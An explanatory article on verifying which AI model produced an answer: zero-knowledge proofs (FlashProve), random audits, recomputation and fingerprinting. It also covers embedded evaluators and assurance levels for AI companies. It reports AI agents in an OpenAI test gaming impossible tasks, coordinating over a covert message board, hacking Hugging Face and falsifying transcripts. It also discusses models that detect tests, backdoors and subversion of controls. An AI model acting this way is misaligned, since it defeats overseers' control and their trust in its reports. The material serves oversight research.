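An enclave's remote attestation can show which model is running, but only to people who trust the chip's manufacturer. A cryptographic method removes the need for that trust. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes one set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, which lets anyone verify that those weights produced it. If an auditor checks such proofs during its tests and names the commitment in its report, users can check the proofs attached to their own answers against the same commitment.

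On November 2, 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several other institutions, including EPFL and MIT, released FlashProve, an open-source prototype of this method. It works in four steps:

1. The provider encodes the weights and computes the commitment. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Each user downloads about 6 MB once.
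2. A user sends a question. The provider answers without waiting for a proof and keeps a record of the question and the answer.
3. Later, separate hardware repeats the computation from the record. It writes down the multiplications, roundings and other operations, and turns this trace into a proof.
4. The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer. It needs neither the weights nor an AI processor.

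Write C for the commitment, x for the input, y for the output and θ for the secret weights. The provider proves that it knows a θ for which

commit(θ) = C and f(x; θ) = y

The user knows C, x and y, but not θ. A good proof system is complete, meaning that an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes, and sound, meaning that a dishonest provider has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted. FlashProve is designed for 128-bit security, so a forger should need about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The proof is also zero-knowledge, so it reveals nothing about the weights or activations, but the user has to know the model's architecture.

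It may seem odd that a user can check a computation with far less work than it takes to repeat it. A simpler problem shows how this is possible. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, M and N, gives a third table, P, and that each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The usual way of multiplying them takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a column r of 1,000 random numbers and test whether

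M(Nr) = Pr

which takes only three million. If P contains an error, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided r comes from a large enough range of numbers.

Systems like FlashProve extend random checks to a whole computation and hide the numbers involved. They derive the random choices from hashes of what the provider has already fixed, so the provider can't pick ones that suit it and the user doesn't have to take part. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic also expects the system to resist attacks by quantum computers, because it relies on hash functions.

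### What FlashProve can prove so far

Such proofs used to take many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had already produced a proof for the same model. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a detailed Chinese account of FlashProve's technical report, gives figures for both:

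| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the request | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Provider's hardware | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | One H100, a data-centre processor |
| Time to produce a proof | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds alone, about 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | 17.7 hours | 17 seconds |

An H100 is much faster than a DGX Spark, so comparing proving times overstates how much the method improved. But the size of the proof doesn't depend on the hardware, and it fell by a factor of about 5,000.

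Part of the speed comes from Maverick using only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Many of its layers contain 128 blocks of weights called experts. For each token, a component called the router picks one of them, which runs together with another expert that all tokens share. FlashProve records only the experts that ran and checks that the router picked the right one. Requests in the same batch also share some of the work of checking the weights.

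In its main test, FlashProve verified one output token about every nine seconds. Most reports give its speed as 110 tokens per second, but that figure counts every token in the request, including the user's question. It comes from a batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each, which takes about 223 seconds. Each proof in the main test checked only the first output token after the question, so a batch of that size verifies 24 output tokens.

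This matters less than it seems, because the time did not measurably increase when the researchers checked every token of the reply. In that test, FlashProve verified about 39 reply tokens per second.

Random sampling is a bigger complication. In the main test, the proof showed that the output token was the one the committed model scored highest. Chatbots often draw the next token at random instead, with more probable tokens drawn more often. A dishonest provider could then output a token from another model and, if the committed model gave that token a low probability, claim it was an unusual draw. To rule this out, the provider would have to fix the random numbers in advance and prove that it used them.

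FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. The standing instructions that a commercial chatbot receives before each conversation can be longer than that. The user needs the complete input to check a proof, so a developer that keeps those instructions secret would have to reveal them or find a way to prove claims about them too.

The proofs also cover an unusual version of the model. The researchers took publicly available four-bit weights and converted the model to calculate in whole numbers. Companies usually run models with floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of digits and a position for the decimal point. The two versions can choose different tokens, so a provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept that some honest answers fail the check. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, a rival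 start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, can handle about 16,000 tokens but also uses whole numbers for its matrix multiplications. Attestable describes its results as preliminary.

The main obstacle is the GPU time needed to produce a proof, which was about 72 times that needed to run the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. 孙 explains that this comparison covers only the stage in which the model reads its input. Writing a reply takes additional time, so the ratio should be lower for requests with long replies. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve, which Anthropic describes as "intermediate progress".

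### How far to trust the checking program

A user who relies on these proofs also relies on the program that checks them. Claude, whose choices can be hard to audit, helped build FlashProve. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

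FlashProve comes with two checking programs. The researchers wrote one in Lean and proved that it accepts only claims covered by their soundness theorem. It is slow, so users would normally run the other, a faster program written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ program is correct but not a mathematical guarantee.

The theorem also doesn't cover the whole system. Pogorelec explains that the protocol exists in three versions, in the paper, in Lean and in the running code, and that the researchers don't promise that all three match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs isn't formally verified. An error in it could leak information about the weights, but it couldn't get a false claim past a correct checker, because soundness has to hold against any provider, including one that writes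 its own software.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, gives similar advice about using Lean in general. A successful check is important evidence, but if an AI wrote the code, people should run further tests before relying on it. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through.

### Checking one answer in a thousand

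A provider doesn't have to prove every answer to make cheating risky. Suppose a share f of its answers comes from another model, and someone picks k answers at random and demands proofs. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest answer, so the chance of catching at least one false one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the provider swaps the model for 1 per cent of answers, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. If the provider swaps it for only 0.1 per cent, it takes about 3,000 checks to have the same chance.

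If proving a request takes 72 times the GPU time of answering it, proving one request in a thousand adds about 7 per cent to total GPU time, or 9 per cent at the higher figure. A service with a million short requests a day would need 1,000 proofs a day. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could produce them in under three hours, and they would take up about 19 GB.

Random checks strongly deter a provider from using a cheaper model to save money, because using one for only a tiny share of answers saves very little. They are a poor defence against an attacker with a particular target. If someone tampers with ten answers out of a million, 1,000 random checks have only a 1 per cent chance of finding one of them. A hospital or bank worried about such an attack would need proofs for all of its own requests. Even then, FlashProve produces the proof after the answer, so a user may act on a false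 answer before the check fails.

The formula also holds only if the provider can't influence which answers get checked. The provider must not know the selection when it answers, which is possible because the proofs can be produced afterwards. It also has to fix its complete record of requests before the draw, or it could leave out the ones it answered falsely. The checker should count a missing proof as a failed check, because otherwise a cheating provider could blame a technical fault whenever a false answer was selected. At the May workshop, Anjay Friedman of the research organisation RAND discussed how to keep such records securely for later checks.

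### Repeating the computation instead

Running the model again is another way to check an answer, and it takes less computation. The provider records the model's inputs and outputs, and a second party with the same weights reruns a random sample of the inputs and compares the outputs. Anyone with enough hardware can do this for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the check has to be done by someone the developer trusts with the weights, or on a machine that keeps them secret.

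An honest repetition may not give exactly the same result. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI processors add millions of numbers in an order that can depend on the type of chip and how many requests it is handling at once.

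The differences are usually tiny, but when two possible tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks. All later tokens depend on that choice, so the rest of the reply may be completely different. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small difference can also send a token to another expert. The checker can limit the effect by feeding the recorded reply back into the model and comparing one token at a time. It must then set a tolerance for the remaining differences. If the tolerance is too small, the checker will accuse honest providers, and if it is too large, a provider could use a slightly compressed model without being detected.

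Engineers can remove the problem by making the processor always add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, did this in 2025 and lost about 20 per cent of normal processing speed. DeepSeek has since reported a much smaller loss for its V4 model. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg, who also worked on FlashProve, presented another prototype that deals with these differences.

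Fingerprints of the activations offer a more tolerant test. An ordinary hash would flag every rounding difference, because it changes completely if a single digit of its input changes. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a kind of hash that stays similar when the input is similar. The provider records these fingerprints as the model generates text, and another provider later runs the same model and compares its own. This check takes a fraction of the original computation. In the researchers' tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. However, the tests covered only the changes they tried, and a provider that knows the method might look for others.

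Some methods need less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and still avoid giving the checker a full copy of the weights. For instance, a provider can commit to all the intermediate numbers of a computation and reveal only a few that the checker picks at random. Another approach builds on secure multi-party computation, in which several machines work on data that none of them can read alone. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds a check to such a system and finds it about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method of the time, on a model with 7 billion weights. The check withstood many kinds of attack, but it doesn't offer the same guarantees as a zero-knowledge proof.

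For an open-weight model, there is little reason to use a zero-knowledge proof, because anyone can repeat the computation. The proofs are most useful for closed models, where outsiders are not allowed to hold the weights. But closed models are often the largest, so the proofs would also add the most to their developers' computing costs. A developer could let a trusted evaluator recompute a few hundred answers a day and reserve zero-knowledge proofs for users who trust neither the developer nor the evaluator.

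### Proofs about training

A commitment fixes the weights but does not show how the developer produced them. Some of the most contested claims about a model concern its training, such as how much computing power it took or whether the data included private records. SB 53, for example, sets its threshold by computing power. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that enforcing such thresholds depends on self-reporting, because no technical method exists for verifying training. They note that, according to recent studies, zero-knowledge proofs are promising for this purpose but impractical for the largest models.

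At 110 tokens per second, a single H100 would take roughly 4,300 years to prove that a model had processed Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens once. Training also involves calculating how to correct each weight, which takes more computation than processing the text. Because the weights change at every step, one commitment to them isn't enough. A system designed for training would avoid some of this work, but it would still have to be far faster than FlashProve.

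Random checks could also help verify how a model was trained. The developer would commit to its data, its random numbers and a series of checkpoints. An auditor would pick a few pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random and repeat the training between them. If the results match, the developer probably trained the model as it described. Rounding differences are a bigger problem than when checking a single answer, because they can build up over thousands of steps. The auditor also needs access to the data and the weights, and enough processors to repeat part of an expensive run.

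With a complete training record, such checks could even support a claim that the developer did not use certain material. The checks would have to go back to the random weights at the start of training, since a developer could otherwise train on medical files first and begin the record afterwards. Even then, the developer could process the medical files with another model and train on the text it generated. The training record would be accurate and contain no medical files, but some of their contents might still have reached the finished model.

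No developer of a leading model seems to have published a proof of this kind. At the May workshop, researchers from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed zero-knowledge proofs of the amount of computing used in training. The workshop's report lists assurance about training as a topic for future research.

Governments that agreed to restrict training would also need to detect models that a company trained without declaring them. Proof that the company's processors had answered customers' questions would not rule out other work. To check for it, inspectors could measure how much power a data centre uses, or require regular proof that its processors' memory holds only the declared programs. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools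 for verifying such an agreement aren't ready to deploy. David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### A valid proof from an unsafe model

Even a conclusive proof shows only which weights produced an answer, not whether the answer is true. Whether the weights are safe depends on the audit. If the auditor missed a backdoor, the model that users verify still contains it. A model that behaved well in the audit only because it detected a test would also pass verification, since its weights are the same in normal use.

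A product can also become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. The developer might remove a content filter, give the model access to a user's email or change its standing instructions to make it less cautious. A check that covers the complete input would show the new instructions, but not the removal of a filter that screened the model's finished answers. Auditors who want their findings to apply to the whole product would also need commitments to these other parts and some way to check that the provider uses the committed versions.

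Anthropic suggests that a developer could also use such proofs to show how thoroughly a model had searched for faults. Before releasing a software update, the developer could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security holes and found none. This would be better evidence than an unsupported promise, and readers could see from the prompts what the model was told to look for. But the developer could get the same proof for a badly flawed update if the model was bad at finding security holes.

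## Evaluators inside AI companies and their right to publish

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a closed model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that such tests could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of the hacking was an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so evaluators who tested only final checkpoints before release would not have tested it.

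Apollo Research adds that a company's staff often use new models long before the public does. By the time of release, a model with goals its developer doesn't want could already have set up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or interfered with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company as much as on the model, so evaluators need to know whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. They can't learn either by querying the model. Apollo Research therefore calls for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

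METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, said in September that they would welcome evaluators with employee-level access.

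Preparing transcripts for outside reviewers can help a company find problems it missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

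### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, after the company invited them back twice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven agreed questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the hacking test contributed.

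In the test, tens of thousands of AI agents each tried to break into a piece of software from their own sandbox. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found they could leave messages for one another in the service that fetched software, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By then they could already generate the secret string that counted as proof of success. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, so they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

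On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for use of the message board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

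This is a practical way to reduce the completeness problem, because a sample from one record can reveal gaps in another. It does not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI supplied both records. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently only as small experiments. An auditor may therefore have to consider whether the model, as well as the company, has tampered with the evidence.

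The three investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for them to read. They left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which made errors that they didn't catch for some time. Other copies of the same model had been among the agents on the message board. The investigators could not test how the main model involved would behave in other circumstances, only reconstruct what it had done, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The company told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

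The agreement also excluded several questions about OpenAI itself, such as whether its safeguards had been effective and whether its own inquiry was sound. The investigators looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, although the agents later compromised some of OpenAI's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page report, and that only OpenAI's covers the days before and after. The public therefore still depends largely on OpenAI to learn what went wrong there.

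OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that a report can't be called independent if OpenAI had so much editorial control over it.

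Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident. They write that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell from the published text which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

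### What the companies promised and what they signed

Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that both companies privately sought significant control over publication. The companies worried that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that to judge a model's risk, evaluators sometimes need information that a company regards as valuable intellectual property.

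The evaluators had published their own terms on September 18. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It contains five conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
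- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and have direct contact with the company's board.
- Companies should not be able to retaliate against unwelcome findings, for example through lawsuits, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding.
- Evaluators should get the same access as highly privileged employees, and speak with staff one to one.

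The forum's members include METR and AVERI, so the evaluators were partly negotiating on their own behalf. Having employees watch embedded teams, as Reuters describes, would make candid one-to-one conversations difficult. The letter allows for some limits on publication, through a time-limited redaction process to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. A company could justify many deletions on intellectual property grounds.

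The terms of METR's reviews can vary considerably even with the same company. On October 20, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report under an older agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering any conclusions.

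Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced better terms for six METR staff. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes their access to tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

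OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which give each assessor what its particular assessment needs. The main differences are these:

| | METR's October 20 review of Anthropic | METR staff inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report | Nearly that of Anthropic's own risk team, with company hardware and workspace | Selected checkpoints, code, data, monitoring systems and staff |
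| Scope | One section of the report | Anthropic's models and safety practices | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Veto | Yes | No | No general veto, but limits on some evidence |
| Redaction | Any part | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information |
| Length | A single review | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR's standard policy is to take no payment from companies for independent assessments, although it accepts free use of their models. During its six days at OpenAI, METR received free model use worth about $400,000.

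Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the OpenAI agreements. A team of six will investigate subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. It will check whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

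Under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The rule for interviews is stricter. For example, if an engineer tells the team that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo Research can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently, for instance from system logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research may tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence from its own staff, who are often the first to know about a problem.

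Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI says they fulfill a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz also questions Goodfire's role. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

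### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first major test of embedded evaluation at Anthropic was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on November 5, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

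METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

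When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less specialised in passing tests than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its former speed without the extra help from AI.

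METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

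METR says Anthropic has the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the narrow redactions announced on October 15. METR's stay began two months before that announcement, so the assessment may have followed earlier terms, in which case later reports will be a better test of the new ones. If the new terms did apply, the redactions described as "narrow" can include any non-public information.

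The assessment still revealed something that an outsider could not have learned from public documents. In August, Anthropic had stated publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

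In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models, so it is unclear whether METR's findings influenced the decision.

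### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR isn't independent enough, doesn't have enough staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke at will.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who has lived with or dated someone under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same independence rules.

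METR's record is better than this suggests. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It published the original review alongside a version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what had changed. An evaluator that was merely protecting Anthropic is unlikely to have published these reviews or criticised the August report in November.

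Even with these reviews, evaluators could still soften their reports to stay on good terms with a company. METR needs companies to keep inviting it, and the investigators of the Hugging Face breach acknowledged that such concerns affected their drafting. Social ties could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. An evaluator that refuses payment has one less incentive to please a company, but it still has a reason to do so if it depends on the company for access.

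The evidence on staffing supports Gyges more clearly. Two and a half full-time people can investigate one well-chosen question over eleven weeks, but they can't supervise everything a large AI company does. At OpenAI, three investigators had to leave most of the reading to an AI model they considered unreliable. Both cases suggest an embedded team has to choose a few important questions and leave others unexamined.

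Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the objection about authority still applies. A bank supervisor has a regulator behind it that can compel the bank to act. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. Only a law could give evaluators a right of access that a company can't withdraw, and such laws raise questions about who should oversee the auditors.

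In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It partly agrees with its critic on that point. The dispute is mostly about Amodei's proposal to have evaluators verify that companies follow their safety practices and commitments.

### Verified claims or published evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out one way to organise this work. The developer makes specific safety claims, the evaluators try to verify or refute them, and the public gets a report. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give little weight to their findings.

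In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the science is ready for verification, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove and nobody has settled how to measure that risk. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

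Publication would let companies learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Such exchanges are legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Publication would also involve outside scientists, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but stand to gain less than company employees from faster development. Other experts could also judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company could choose a lenient evaluator and few people would notice.

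Apollo Research's work at OpenAI may answer part of this objection, because its four claims are much more specific than a general promise of safety. But if the team finds that training did not encourage subversion, other researchers need to know which parts of the training it examined, and how, to judge whether it would have found a problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access.

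Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out. The Hugging Face report described its methods in an appendix but didn't include the investigators' prompts or code. The redactions at Anthropic are a harder problem, because Cotra wants rivals to learn from published evidence and Anthropic wants to prevent some of that learning. A company could often explain how it monitors its models without helping competitors build better ones. But if it publishes evidence about how it speeds up its own research, the details that show the risk may also show others how to do the same.

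Anthropic's reason for the redactions could therefore be sincere, but the redactions also protect its commercial position. Without seeing the redacted material, readers can't separate the two motives or check how METR interpreted the evidence. That check matters because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations with significant uncertainty. A second evaluator with the same access could examine the material in confidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion as METR.

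## Making audits a duty, and checking the auditors

METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. A government could require companies to admit auditors, but it would have to specify how thorough the audits must be. Otherwise a company could pay someone to test one model for a week and say it had complied. The government would also need a way to check the auditors, who may have their own reasons to be lenient.

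### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence the finished audit gives, rather than by what the auditor may look at, as Charnock and colleagues' scale does. The levels differ mainly in how much dishonesty by the company an audit could withstand.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Dishonesty it could withstand | Rough cost |
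|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through queries with the filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Very little, because the auditor mostly takes the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; incident records; staff from several departments | Selective reporting of good results, but not deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
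| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; the training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment, but not sabotage of the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware and unannounced visits to data centres | Determined deception by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year |

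Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every developer whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They suggest that the leaders could be defined as companies that released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Moonshot would be borderline, since Raschka found its Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

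In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and access to internal data, but covered a single question. A full AAL-2 audit would examine the company's safety practices more broadly.

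The scale applies to companies because an audit that is accurate about a product can still be wrong about its developer. The developer may run a more dangerous model internally, or change the product's settings after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds records.

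### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that its model's weights are protected against theft. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI developers.

At AAL-1, the auditor would read the company's security policy and a signed statement that staff follow it. The auditor might notice that the policy doesn't mention backup copies. Testing the product would help little, because a company that guards its public service well can still poorly protect the servers that store the weights. At most, the auditor could conclude that the documents had no obvious gaps.

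At AAL-2, the auditor would check whether staff follow the policy. The auditor could interview the security team, read reports of past break-ins, and check who approved access for a sample of the accounts that can reach the weights. Such checks would probably expose a careless company, but they could miss a fault that affects few accounts. If the company should have closed 20 of 2,000 accounts, a random sample of 50 would miss all 20 about 60 per cent of the time. A company could also hide an account by leaving it off the list the auditor samples from.

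An AAL-3 auditor can examine any machine, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's list. It would test every important security measure directly and could watch for large outgoing transfers as they happen. It would also compare the company's total use of computing power with its known projects, which should reveal any large undeclared model. Tampering with the monitoring software or the chips could still fool the auditor.

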